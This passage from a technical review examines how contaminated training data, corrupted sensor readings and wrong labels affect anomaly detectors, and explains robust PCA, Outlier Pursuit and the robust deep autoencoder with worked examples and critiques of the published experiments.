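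The neural detectors were also tuned more than most of the classical ones. Ozbek and colleagues searched 426 settings for the autoencoder and 216 for the LSTM autoencoder, and chose among the finalists partly by their F1 under 10% similarity-targeted injection, so the selection somewhat favored robustness. Most of the classical detectors ran with default or near-default settings.

### Earlier measurements on network traffic

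One of the fuller studies of deep detectors under contamination before 2025 came from network security. In *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024) trained six detectors on traffic containing 0%, 5%, 8% and 12% attack records. They drew the contamination from a separate pool of attacks and kept the mix of the test set the same at every level, which avoided one of the SWaT study's difficulties. Each figure is an average of 20 runs. As in the SWaT study, they used labelled data to set the threshold, choosing the one with the best F1 on a fifth of the test set and excluding that fifth from the final scoring.

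Besides an ordinary autoencoder, they tested five other designs:

- DAGMM fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to an autoencoder's codes and errors.
- NeuTraL AD learns several transformations of each sample and checks how well a network can match them to the original.
- ALAD is built on a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce realistic samples and another learns to spot them.
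- DUAD is an autoencoder that regularly re-selects its own training data by clustering.
- DSEBM learns an "energy" that should be low for normal data.

| Detector | KDDCUP, 0% → 12% | NSL-KDD, 0% → 12% | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 0% → 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.938 → 0.699 | 0.942 → 0.813 | 0.602 → 0.234 |
| DAGMM | 0.938 → 0.407 | 0.860 → 0.777 | 0.417 → 0.159 |
| NeuTraL AD | 0.937 → 0.817 | 0.944 → 0.821 | 0.617 → 0.248 |
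| ALAD | 0.947 → 0.826 | 0.894 → 0.837 | 0.495 → 0.350 |
| DUAD | 0.968 → 0.913 | 0.926 → 0.787 | 0.573 → 0.433 |
| DSEBM | 0.967 → 0.925 | 0.934 → 0.785 | 0.329 → 0.318 |

On KDDCUP, which comes from a simulated military network of the 1990s, the autoencoder declines gradually, as it does on SWaT. It scores 0.938 with clean data, 0.827 at 5% contamination, 0.714 at 8% and 0.699 at 12%. DAGMM falls much further, which Nkashama and colleagues attribute to the hidden attacks influencing its density estimate and pushing normal samples towards regions of low density. DAGMM's results also vary a great deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.139 at 12%.

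KDDCUP is known for its duplicated records, and NSL-KDD is a revised version of it. If duplicated attacks behave like the tight clusters that did the most damage in the two-axis example, contamination should hurt less on NSL-KDD. It does for DAGMM and the autoencoder, but DSEBM and DUAD have small losses on KDDCUP and losses of about 0.15 on NSL-KDD, so duplication cannot be the only factor.

On the newer CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data, whose attacks look more like ordinary traffic, the autoencoder's F1 falls by more than half. Attacks make up 16.9% of that dataset. In a test set with the same share, flagging every sample would give an F1 of 0.29, which is higher than the autoencoder's F1 at 12% contamination.

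### When there is nothing left to lose

DSEBM has the smallest F1 drop in the last column of the table, only 0.011, but this doesn't show that it resists contamination. Its F1 started at 0.329, barely above the score for flagging everything, so it had little ability to separate attacks from normal traffic for contamination to damage.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) saw the same effect with SLAD, a detector they introduced in *Fascinating Supervisory Signals and Where to Find Them*. SLAD takes random subsets of a record's features, converts each subset to a fixed-length vector and trains a network to recover the relative sizes of the subsets. A large error marks the record as anomalous. The team trained SLAD and seven competitors with contamination between 2% and 10%. AUROC generally fell as contamination rose, with some fluctuation, and SLAD stayed ahead of the others.

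On two datasets made from Amazon and Yelp reviews, however, almost every detector had a flat curve. With clean training data, the best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.605 on Amazon and 0.664 on Yelp, and another scored 0.500 and 0.501, which is chance level. Xu and colleagues conclude that the datasets' features carry little information about which reviews are anomalous. Including such datasets in an average robustness score would make every method look more robust than it is.

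The sweep has another weakness at the higher contamination levels. Half of the anomalies in each dataset went into the test set, and the other half were available as contamination. Where these ran out, Xu and colleagues made new ones by swapping 5% of the features between two real anomalies. Their thyroid dataset has 93 anomalies and about 1,840 normal training samples, so 10% contamination requires about 204 anomalies, but at most 47 real ones are available. Because the dataset has only six features, 5% is less than one feature, and the artificial anomalies must be exact copies of real ones or differ from them in a single value. The upper end of the thyroid curve therefore reflects repeated anomalies more than varied new ones.

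An older comparison on images has almost no signal. It uses the detector f-AnoGAN, which trains a generative adversarial network on normal images and then an encoder that maps each image back to the generator's input. An image gets a high score if the regenerated version differs from the original. In *Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data*, Berg, Ahlberg and Felsberg (2019) compared training f-AnoGAN on clean data with training it on data containing 2% anomalies. They used photographs of cars, with other objects as anomalies, and microscope images of cells, with debris as anomalies.

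| Detector and score | Cars, 0% → 2% | Cells, 0% → 2% |
|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN, default score | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.45 → 0.43 |
| f-AnoGAN, error after rescaling each image's contrast | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| Berg and colleagues' detector | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.89 |

The default f-AnoGAN score was below chance even with clean training data, so its drop of 0.01 or 0.02 under contamination means little. Choosing a detector only by the size of the drop would favor this one, which does not work. On the cells, correcting for contrast made f-AnoGAN useful, and 2% contamination then lowered its score by 0.02. The new detector trains the encoder together with the generator. Berg and colleagues say it maintains its results under contamination, which is right for the cells. On the cars its score fell by 0.08, a larger drop than for either version of f-AnoGAN in the table, although it was still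 the best of the three.

### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies build their contaminated sets more carefully. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) tests a network pretrained to work on new tables, which takes reference records as input instead of adjusting its weights to them. The reference sets contain 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% anomalies, and each set includes all the anomalies from the less contaminated ones. The test set stays fixed and holds half of the anomalies. Differences in results between contamination levels therefore come from the added contamination, not from chance in which anomalies were drawn.

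The detector has an optional cleaning step for contaminated reference data. On clean reference data, this step lowers performance by 0.5 points, which is not a statistically significant loss. This is useful to the plant's engineers, who do not know whether their log is clean and would want protection that does little harm if it is.

Such a design needs many anomalies, so the study was limited to eight datasets in which at least 30% of samples are anomalous. They include tumour measurements and spam emails, where the "anomalies" are a large second class rather than rare events. The spam test set has only four normal samples, so each determines a quarter of the AUROC, and the resulting curve is the noisiest of the eight.

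Image benchmarks are also short of anomalies. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of products with and without defects. At 5% contamination, each training set combines 3,629 clean images with 193 defective ones. The paper repeats the experiment with different defective images, each time removing them from the test set so that no detector is tested on an image it was trained on. The LSTM autoencoder's test on SWaT lacked this precaution.

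*Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) tests contamination of up to 30% in time series. It gives its detector, CAPS, 100 training windows from each of 17 files and replaces a growing share of them with anomalous windows. At 20% to 30% contamination, CAPS still produces useful results, but the decline in performance becomes clearer, especially on a metric related to average precision that tolerates slightly misplaced anomaly boundaries.

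In TODS, one of the same paper's benchmarks, about 74% of the training windows contain an anomaly. A window counts as contaminated if even one of its points is anomalous, so a small share of anomalous points can contaminate a large share of windows. If 1% of the seconds in the SWaT log were anomalous and scattered at random, about a quarter of all 30-second windows would contain at least one, compared with only about 1% if the same seconds came in a single block. When a model trains on windows rather than single records, the contamination ratio of the records can therefore badly understate the share of contaminated training samples.

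### Corrupted values

In the SWaT study, every detector trained with feature noise stayed close to its clean F1 at every budget, including the detectors that collapsed under injection. The noise was very small, so this result does not show that corrupted readings are harmless.

The experimenters added random noise to every channel of each selected record, with a standard deviation 0.15 times that of the channel, and clipped the results to the range from 0 to 1. Ignoring the clipping, this noise raises a channel's variance by 0.15², or 2.25%, in the perturbed records only. At the 10% budget, the variance of the whole training set rises by about 0.2%. The noise averages zero and is independent across channels, so it has no pattern that a short code could represent.

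Small noise and gross errors have very different effects in the valve-and-flow plant. Suppose the valve reading, measured from its average, is always 1 or −1, equally often, and the flow is exactly twice the valve reading. PCA with a one-number code, or the equivalent linear autoencoder, fits a line with a slope of 2. Noise on the scale of the SWaT experiment, added to a tenth of the records, moves the slope to about 2.003. Now suppose instead that every valve reading is exact, and so is every flow reading except in one record out of 100, where the flow sensor emits a spike of +50 or −50 unrelated to the valve. The slope jumps to about 14, and the ordinary record (1, 2) gets a squared error of 0.73 instead of zero.

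The SWaT experiment could not include spikes like these, because clipping would have removed them, and it did not include stuck sensors or shifted calibrations. Ozbek and colleagues say that the result does not extend to errors that are biased, coordinated or persistent. These are the errors a network can learn, since a stuck sensor, for example, gives the same wrong reading thousands of times.

Most other evidence on corrupted values comes from papers that propose robust autoencoders and typically test them by flipping pixels in images of digits. *ADBench* includes a more general test, though of useless data more than false data. It adds columns of uniform random noise to tables, up to half as many as the original features. Detectors trained with full labels lost at most 5% of their AUROC, since labels help them ignore uninformative columns. Detectors trained without labels, or with labels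 only for anomalies, lost up to 10%. The original values stayed intact, so this noise is easier to withstand than errors in the values themselves.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels are a separate problem from contamination only when a detector also learns from a few known anomalies, such as attacks that the plant's operators have confirmed.

The standard example is Deep SAD. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as an extension of the one-class network Deep SVDD. Let d be the distance between a sample's representation and the centre c. An unlabelled sample, or one labelled normal, adds d² to the training loss, so training pulls it towards the centre. A labelled anomaly adds 1/d², so training pushes it away.

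The inverse term amplifies the effect of some wrong labels. An ordinary sample at distance d from the centre is pulled inwards with strength 2d, and a labelled anomaly is pushed outwards with strength 2/d³. The two are equal at d = 1, but at d = 0.5 the pull is 1 and the push is 16. A normal sample mislabelled "anomalous" usually starts close to the centre, where the push is strongest. At d = 0.5, the push on it equals the combined pull on 16 normal samples at the same distance. An anomaly mislabelled "normal" is pulled inwards like any other contamination.

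The experiments with Deep SAD test only the second of these errors. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues used three image collections with ten classes each. They treated one class as normal and the other nine as anomalous, and mixed anomalies from all nine into the unlabelled training images. They also included correctly labelled anomalies from just one of the nine classes, which made up 5% of the training set. They repeated this for every pairing of a normal class with a labelled anomaly class, which gives 90 experiments for each level of contamination.

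AUROC fell for every method as contamination rose. It fell least for Deep SAD, most clearly on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three datasets. The paper's hypothesis was that labelled anomalies would help the network recognise similar ones hidden in the unlabelled data. This can explain only part of the result, because about eight in nine of the hidden anomalies came from classes with no labelled examples. The comparison also gave the shallow methods some advantage over Deep SAD, because their settings were tuned on a tenth of the test set.

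Later work kept this design. *ESAD* (2020) repeated the experiment with more competing methods. *SetAD* (2025) applied it to tabular data, raising contamination of the unlabelled data from 2% to 20% on six datasets. Average precision fell for every method, but less steeply for SetAD, which judges samples in small groups instead of one at a time. On product photographs, *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* hides defective images among the normal ones and adds a few labelled defects from the test collection. These are all contamination experiments in which the detector also gets some labels, all of them correct.

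*Near Out-of-Distribution Detection for Low-Resolution Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues, 2022) shows how much depends on the label alone. The researchers simulated radar echoes from helicopter-like targets with one, two, four or six rotor blades. They treated one type as normal and added anomalies of another type, equal to 1% of the training set. Deep SVDD received these anomalies as normal data in one condition, and as labelled anomalies to push away in another.

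| Training data | AUROC, one normal type | AUROC, two normal types |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no anomalies | 0.830 | 0.783 |
| 1% anomalies treated as normal | 0.808 | 0.760 |
| 1% anomalies labelled as anomalous | 0.939 | 0.935 |

Mislabelling the anomalies lowered the score by about 0.02 compared with leaving them out, well within the spread between the ten runs (the standard deviations are about 0.07). Compared with labelling them correctly, it lowered the score by 0.13 with one normal type and 0.175 with two. Most of the loss from a wrong label was therefore the missed gain from a correct one. That gain depends on the method, however. Deep RPO, a variant that measures distance from the centre in many random directions, improved only from 0.836 with clean data to 0.842 with correctly labelled anomalies.

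*ADBench* tests the effect of wrong labels on methods that use them, including both anomalies labelled normal and normal samples labelled anomalous. It starts with a label for every training anomaly and flips up to half of all labels. With 5% of labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by 1.52% for methods that learn from labelled anomalies and unlabelled data, and by 1.91% for fully supervised classifiers, while larger shares did serious damage.

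A 5% label error rate can make half of the anomaly labels wrong. If 50 of 1,000 training samples are anomalies and all labels are equally likely to be flipped, about 2 or 3 anomalies are labelled normal and about 47 normal samples are labelled anomalous, roughly as many as the anomalies that keep their correct label. AUROC probably falls only slightly because the 47 mislabelled normal samples are scattered among some 900 correctly labelled ones, which outnumber them about 19 to 1, whereas the real anomalies often lie in separate regions.

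That protection weakens when labels are scarce. *ADGym* (2023) compares design choices for deep detectors, such as network types and loss functions, with only ten labelled anomalies per dataset. Flipping 10% of the training labels noticeably reduced both AUROC and average precision, and flipping 5% did only slightly less harm. If the ten labelled anomalies were drawn after 10% of the labels had been flipped, about two thirds of them would be normal samples in a dataset with 5% anomalies. A plant with ten confirmed attacks is closer to this situation than to that of *ADBench*, so checking those ten by hand would be well worth the time.

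### What the three kinds of noise share, and where they part

Errors do the most harm when they repeat. Independent errors in the SWaT readings cancelled out, and correctly labelled neighbours outvoted randomly flipped labels. *ADBench* also tested training with every anomaly repeated up to six times, which would raise a 5% share of anomalies to about 24%. The median AUROC of detectors trained without labels fell by 16.43%. The test anomalies were repeated too, but that leaves a given detector's AUROC unchanged, so the drop came from the repeats in the training data.

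Most experiments on wrong labels and corrupted values use random errors, but real errors often have a cause that repeats. An operator who always records attacks five minutes early mislabels the same phase of every attack, and a miscalibrated sensor is wrong in the same direction all day. Experiments with random label flips and Gaussian noise probably underestimate the damage from such errors.

Repeated anomalies reduced the performance of detectors trained without labels by 16.43%, but that of methods with some labels by only 0.05%, and fully supervised methods improved by 0.13%. Wrong labels mainly harm the methods that use them. Adding a few confirmed attacks to the training data therefore makes a detector less vulnerable to repeated anomalies but more vulnerable to wrong labels. On these figures, that is a good trade as long as the labels are mostly right.

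Each problem also needs a different repair. An attack record hidden in the training set should be removed entirely, while a mislabelled record needs only a new label. A corrupted reading should be handled individually so that the rest of its record can be kept. If 1% of all readings in a 44-channel log were wrong at random, about 36% of the records would contain at least one error. A method that can only keep or drop whole records would have to discard more than a third of the log to remove the 1% of readings that are wrong.

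## The robust deep autoencoder: splitting the data into a clean part and a sparse part

Robust PCA can repair individual wrong readings and keep the rest of each record if the correct readings follow linear relationships. In *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, Zhou and Paffenroth (2017) replaced the linear part of robust PCA with a neural network and added a version for records that are anomalous as a whole.

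### Robust PCA

The plant's log forms a matrix X, with one row per record and one column per channel. Robust PCA splits it as X = L + S, where L has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of a few patterns, and S is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. For the plant, L would hold the readings as they should have been, and S would hold the gross errors. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (Candès, Li and colleagues, 2009) also applies the split to surveillance video, where L captures the unchanging background and S captures the moving objects.

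The most direct way to state the goal is

minimise rank(L) + λ‖S‖₀ subject to L + S = X

where ‖S‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in S and λ sets the price of one more error relative to one more pattern. This problem is NP-hard, and Zhou and Paffenroth note that it is tractable only for small matrices. Researchers therefore solve a relaxed version:

minimise ‖L‖⁎ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = X

The rank of L counts its nonzero singular values, which measure the strength of its patterns, while the nuclear norm ‖L‖⁎ adds them up. Similarly, ‖S‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries of S instead of counting the nonzero ones. The relaxed problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

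Suppose the valve-and-flow plant produces 100 records, with the valve at 1 or −1 equally often and the flow at twice the valve reading. A sensor spike turns one record from (1, 2) into (1, 52). With λ = 0.1, the robust PCA objective is about 64.8 if S is left empty. Moving the spike into S adds a penalty of 0.1 × 50 = 5 and leaves an L with a nuclear norm of √500 ≈ 22.4, so the total falls to 27.4. No other split gives a lower total, so robust PCA recovers the true readings and the exact size of the spike. With spikes of the same size and frequency, the line fitted by ordinary PCA tilted from a slope of 2 to about 14.

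### What the recovery theorem requires

Candès and colleagues proved that the relaxed problem often returns exactly the right L and S, even though it has twice as many unknowns as there are readings. For a matrix with n rows and n columns, their theorem has four conditions:

1. The patterns in L are spread out, a property called incoherence. Write L = UΣVᵀ, where the r columns of U and V describe how each record and each channel takes part in each pattern. Every row of U and V must have a squared length of at most μr/n, and no entry of UVᵀ may exceed √(μr)/n in absolute value. The number μ is close to 1 for evenly spread patterns and larger for concentrated ones.
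2. The m wrong entries lie in random positions, with every set of m positions equally likely. Their sizes can be anything.
3. The rank of L is at most ρᵣn / (μ(log n)²).
4. The number of wrong entries, m, is at most ρₛn².

Here ρᵣ and ρₛ are fixed positive constants. If the conditions hold, solving the relaxed problem with λ = 1/√n recovers both parts exactly with probability at least 1 − cn⁻¹⁰, for some constant c. Because λ depends only on the size of the matrix, it needs no tuning.

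The first two conditions rule out matrices that have no unique split into L and S. A matrix with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and of rank one, so it could be all L or all S. If the errors fill one column, S has low rank, and no method can reliably tell it from part of L. A level sensor that sticks at zero for the whole log causes this kind of error.

The theorem is also of little use for a long, narrow log. For a rectangular matrix, the rank bound uses the smaller dimension in place of n and the larger one inside the logarithm. With 51 channels and 604,800 records, the bound is about 0.29ρᵣ/μ. Even a single pattern would satisfy it only if ρᵣ were above 3.4, and Candès and colleagues do not give the value of ρᵣ. The method can still work outside these conditions. It split the 100-record example exactly, although the theorem covers that example only if ρᵣ is above 10.

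### When whole records are wrong

An unnoticed attack fills entire rows of X with readings that do not belong to normal operation. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, point out that entry-by-entry methods fail in this setting. Their method, Outlier Pursuit, changes only the penalty:

minimise ‖L‖⁎ + λ Σᵢ ‖Sᵢ‖₂ subject to L + S = X

where ‖Sᵢ‖₂ is the length of row i of S. Four errors of size 1 cost 4 under the entry-wise penalty wherever they lie. Under the row-wise penalty they cost 4 in four different rows but only 2 in the same row, which favours solutions that put a few entire rows into S.

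Suppose that the normal records lie exactly in an r-dimensional subspace. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi prove that Outlier Pursuit finds this subspace, and every anomaly outside it, if

ε / (1 − ε) ≤ 9 / (121μr)

and λ = 3/(7√(εn)), where n is now the number of records. The user needs only an upper bound on the number of anomalies. Unlike the theorem for wrong entries, this one allows anomalies of any kind, so an attacker who repeats the same attack does not break the guarantee.

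In the two-axis example, r = 1 and μ = 1, so the guarantee holds up to a contamination ratio of about 6.9%. Ordinary PCA failed above 3.8%. The guarantee is conservative here, because Outlier Pursuit with a suitable λ succeeds at any ratio below one half, however far away the anomalies are.

The guarantee covers fewer anomalies when some normal patterns are rare. If 1,000 normal records all share one pattern, it covers up to 74 anomalies. If instead 950 of them follow one pattern and the other 50, from a weekly cleaning cycle, follow a perpendicular one, then r = 2 and μ = 10, and it covers only three.

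### Replacing the low-rank part with a network

Real normal data seldom lie in a flat subspace, so Zhou and Paffenroth replace the nuclear norm with the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. Their robust deep autoencoder splits the data as X = L_D + S, where L_D is the part that the network can rebuild from a short code. For corrupted values, the objective is

minimise ‖L_D − D(E(L_D))‖₂ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to X = L_D + S

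with the minimum taken over the network's weights and S. The reasoning is that gross errors are hard to compress, so if a small number of exceptions can go into S, the network can rebuild the rest accurately. For anomalous samples, the row-wise penalty replaces the entry-wise one:

minimise ‖L_D − D(E(L_D))‖₂ + λ Σᵢ ‖Sᵢ‖₂ subject to X = L_D + S

Zhou and Paffenroth also propose a column-wise penalty, although they report no experiment with it.

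| Penalty on S | What it adds up | Kind of noise it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise, ‖S‖₁ | The absolute value of every entry | Scattered wrong readings |
| Row-wise, ‖Sᵀ‖₂,₁ | The length of every row | Anomalous records |
| Column-wise, ‖S‖₂,₁ | The length of every column | A channel that is wrong throughout, such as a dead pixel |

A similar split underlies the robust convolutional autoencoder, a design for images.

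Replacing the nuclear norm with a network has a drawback. The nuclear norm penalizes large values in L, whereas an autoencoder with a fixed code length can rebuild a point anywhere along its learned pattern without penalty. If a linear autoencoder has already learned that flow is twice the valve reading, it can fit the earlier record (1, 52) by treating the flow as wrong by 50 or the valve as wrong by −25. The second correction is smaller, so minimizing the entry-wise objective changes the record to (26, 52). Robust PCA correctly changed the flow instead, because a row as large as (26, 52) would have raised the nuclear norm.

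More channels reduce this danger. If a third reading also equals twice the valve reading, keeping the flow at 52 means changing both other readings, for a penalty of 25 + 50 = 75, so correcting the flow now gives the smaller penalty. The robust deep autoencoder therefore needs several channels that depend on one another, so that correcting a wrong reading adds less penalty than changing the correct readings to match it.

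### The training loop

Ordinary gradient descent handles the network's weights well but not the penalty on S, which has sharp corners at zero. Zhou and Paffenroth therefore alternate between the two. They start with random weights and with S filled with zeros, and then repeat these steps:

1. Subtract S from X to get the training input, L_D = X − S.
2. Train the autoencoder on L_D for a few epochs.
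3. Replace L_D with the network's reconstruction, D(E(L_D)).
4. Put everything that the network failed to rebuild into S, so that S = X − L_D.
5. Shrink S, either entry by entry or row by row.
6. Stop if L_D + S is close enough to X, or if it has barely changed since the previous pass. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

With the row-wise penalty, the detected anomalies are the samples whose rows of S are still nonzero at the end, so the method is transductive. In Zhou and Paffenroth's convergence experiments, each pass had five epochs of network training and one shrinkage step.

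### What a shrinkage step does to an anomaly

The entry-wise step moves every entry of S towards zero by λ and sets it to zero if its absolute value is λ or less. The row-wise step does the same to the length of a whole row. If r is the residual of a sample, meaning the original minus its reconstruction, the new row of S is

s = (1 − λ/‖r‖) r if ‖r‖ > λ, and s = 0 otherwise

Suppose the residual is (3, 4) and λ = 1. Its length is 5, so the step multiplies it by 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 and puts (2.4, 3.2) in S. The remainder, (0.6, 0.8), has length 1 and stays out of S. The entry-wise step would have put (2, 3) in S and left out (1, 1).

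In the next pass, step 1 subtracts S from the original sample. If x is the sample and x̂ its reconstruction, the training input becomes

x − s = x̂ + (0.6, 0.8)

This point is exactly λ away from the sample's reconstruction, in the direction of the original sample. The same holds for any flagged sample, because x − s = x̂ + λr/‖r‖ whenever ‖r‖ > λ. The method therefore keeps flagged samples in training but moves them closer to their reconstructions, and they still pull the network towards the anomaly. The pull is weaker, because the squared error at the start of the next pass is 1 here instead of 25, but it returns in every pass, since step 4 always measures the residual from the original data.

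The two-axis example, where blind training fails above 3.8% contamination with anomalies at distance 5, shows how much this helps. Suppose the line already lies along the normal axis. With λ = 1, the next pass trains on anomalies at distance 1, and the line stays where it is for any ε below 1/(1 + λ²), or 50%. With λ = 2, the limit is 20%. With λ = 5 or more, it is back at 3.8%, because the shrinkage step sets every anomaly's row of S to zero and leaves the training data unchanged.

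This protection depends on the first pass, when S is empty and the network trains on the raw contaminated data. At 5% contamination, if that pass runs until the fit is complete, the line ends up on the anomalies' axis. The anomalies then have zero residual, and the normal samples have a residual of length 1. With λ = 0.5, the shrinkage step flags every normal sample and no anomaly. It also halves the normal training points' distance from the centre, so the wrong axis fits even better in the next pass, and the loop never recovers.

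A short first pass avoids this outcome if the network starts in a reasonable place. At 5% contamination with λ = 1, the line returns to the normal axis from any angle below about 75°, provided each later pass turns it only slightly. The number of epochs before the first shrinkage step therefore matters a great deal, although it is not part of the objective.

### Choosing λ

If λ is zero, there is no penalty for putting data into S. *Robust Auto-encoders* (Zhou, 2016), the master's thesis that preceded the paper, explains that the best solution then puts all the data into S, leaving an L_D of zeros that the network can rebuild perfectly. The training loop gives a slightly different result because its first pass trains on the full data. After that pass, S contains the whole residual of every sample, the network trains on its own reconstructions, and every sample that it did not rebuild perfectly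 counts as an anomaly. If λ is very large, S stays empty, no sample counts as an anomaly, and the method becomes an ordinary autoencoder with blind training.

Between these extremes, λ both limits the influence of anomalies on training and sets the detection threshold, since a sample is flagged only if its residual is longer than λ. A value that protects the network well may flag too many normal samples. A user can instead rank samples by the length of their residuals and set the detection threshold afterwards, as with any other anomaly score.

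Robust PCA has a formula for λ, but the robust deep autoencoder does not. λ also has a slightly different meaning in the autoencoder's objective than in its training loop. The row-wise step in the loop exactly minimizes ½‖r − s‖² + λ‖s‖, whereas the published objective uses an unsquared reconstruction error, so the same value of λ would balance the network and S differently in each.

### No proof that the loop converges

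Zhou and Paffenroth took the idea of alternating from the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard algorithm for robust PCA. ADMM splits a problem into easier pieces and solves them in turn, using a running correction called the multiplier to enforce the constraint that ties the pieces together. Zhou acknowledges in the thesis that the robust autoencoder does not meet ADMM's conditions. The network's weights do not appear in the constraint X = L_D + S, so the method cannot compute the multiplier and keeps only the alternation.

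Zhou and Paffenroth do not prove that the loop converges, or that it reaches a good solution if it does. They note that training a deep autoencoder on its own is not guaranteed to find the global minimum, and they leave the theory to future work. In their experiments, the objective fell quickly in the first 50 iterations and levelled off after about 200 when λ was small, but took longer when λ was large. The biggest drops came at the shrinkage steps.

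A flat objective curve is weak evidence that the split is correct. In the two-axis example, the state in which S contains all the normal samples is also stable, and the objective would level off there too.

### Scoring new records

The loop returns L_D and S only for the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Autoencoders for Collective Corruption Removal*, note that separating each new sample into a clean part and errors requires freezing the weights and running a new optimisation. *Blind Image Denoising and Inpainting Using Robust Hadamard Autoencoders* (2021) likewise describes the method as not inductive, because the network trains on cleaned data and never learns to work from corrupted input.

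A simpler way to find anomalous records is to score new data by the trained network's plain reconstruction error. A December 2018 change to Zhou and Paffenroth's code makes this possible, according to its GitHub page, *Robust Autoencoder*. Plain reconstruction error is less suitable for finding corrupted readings, because one bad reading can distort the latent code and spoil the reconstruction of all the others. In the valve-and-flow plant, plain reconstruction turns (1, 52) into (21, 42), so the correct valve reading appears to be off by 20 and the faulty flow reading by only 10.

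### Experiment one: flipped pixels

Zhou and Paffenroth tested the entry-wise penalty on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. In every image, they flipped between 10 and 350 randomly chosen pixels from dark to bright or the reverse. They then trained a plain autoencoder and a robust one with identical layers, each compressing an image to 196 numbers and then to 49. Both were trained without clean images or labels.

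The networks were judged by how well a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees (50 here), could recognise the digits from their 49-number codes. The forest was trained on two thirds of the images and tested on the rest. A higher error rate meant a worse code.

With 10 to 50 flipped pixels, the two autoencoders did about equally well. Between roughly 80 and 300, the plain autoencoder's error rate was up to 30% higher (probably percentage points, since the paper plots the difference between the two error rates). Above about 300 flipped pixels, or 38% of the image, both autoencoders produced poor codes.

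"Up to" refers to the best result in a grid of noise levels and λ values, with λ from 0.1 to 100. Finding the best λ takes digit labels, which a user with unlabelled data would not have. However, the advantage held over a wide range of λ, so it does not depend on a single setting. The noise also suits the method because the flips are scattered at random, as in the theorem for robust PCA, whereas a dead pixel or stuck sensor would repeat the same error in every sample.

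Results on clean data are less favourable. Zhou's thesis repeats the classification test with λ = 5 on small samples without added noise.

| Data | Robust autoencoder, error rate | Plain autoencoder, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| notMNIST (letters in many fonts) | 15.7% | 18.2% |
| Network packets, predicting the source subnet | 45.5% | 24.8% |

Each image experiment used 500 images, about 165 of them for testing, so the difference is a single image on MNIST and about four on notMNIST. The packet experiment used about 330 test packets, and the difference there is much too large to be chance. The filter probably moved information that the classifier needed into S. An engineer whose log might be clean should weigh this loss against the gains on noisy images.

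Li and colleagues later compared how well different methods restore corrupted images. They set between 10% and 40% of the pixels to black or white and measured the quality of the results in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. Their own method is a simpler autoencoder that has no sparse part S and minimises the sum of absolute errors.

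| Images and share of corrupted pixels | Before restoration | Robust deep autoencoder | Simpler autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10% | 13.23 | 18.55 | 24.38 |
| MNIST, 40% | 7.16 | 10.86 | 16.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 15.06 | 22.41 | 36.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 9.03 | 14.66 | 22.74 |

The robust deep autoencoder removes a good part of the noise in every row, but the simpler method removes much more. The comparison does not isolate the effect of S, though, because the networks also use different layers. Li and colleagues built their own from convolutional layers, which suit images. For the comparison, they ran Zhou and Paffenroth's published code, which uses fully connected layers.

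### Experiment two: other digits among the fours

The test of the row-wise penalty is closer to the problem of contaminated training data. Zhou and Paffenroth mixed 4,859 images of the digit 4 with 265 images of other digits, a contamination ratio of about 5.2%. They trained a robust deep autoencoder with layers of 784, 400 and 200 units on the mixture, without labels, and counted every image with a nonzero row in S as an anomaly. The best F1 was 0.64. An isolation forest with 100 trees reached 0.37, and flagging every image would have given about 0.10.

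These results show that the method finds many of the anomalous digits, but not that splitting off S is the reason. They probably overstate what a user could achieve.

Zhou and Paffenroth chose λ by computing F1 against the true labels of the same images on which they report the result. They acknowledge that this makes the method semi-supervised, but argue that the choice depends on representing the normal samples well and not on the form of the anomalies. Computing F1 still requires knowing which images are anomalous, which someone who needs a detector would not know. Zhou and Paffenroth tuned the isolation forest's threshold the same way, trying anomaly shares from 0.01 to 0.69, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But both scores are best cases, and the paper does not include a rule for choosing λ without labels.

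The more serious gap is that the experiment did not include a plain autoencoder as a baseline, as a footnote states. An isolation forest splits images on one pixel at a time, whereas an autoencoder learns how pixels vary together, so a plain autoencoder might also have beaten the forest by a wide margin. The gain from 0.37 to 0.64 therefore combines the effect of using an autoencoder with the effect of making it robust. Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Deep Outlier Detection Analysis and a Scalable Hyper-Ensemble Solution*, later ran both autoencoders on a similar contaminated task with fours as the normal class. The average AUROC was 0.863 for the robust version and 0.857 for the plain one, a difference much smaller than the variation between settings.

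The reported λ is also hard to interpret. According to the text, the search covered values from 0.00001 to 0.00015, but the best value was 0.00065, more than four times the upper limit. Kim's course slides, *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, list four values from the paper's illustration of how λ affects S, and three of them are also above the stated range. The range is therefore probably a mistake, so readers cannot tell how many values Zhou and Paffenroth tried before picking the best.

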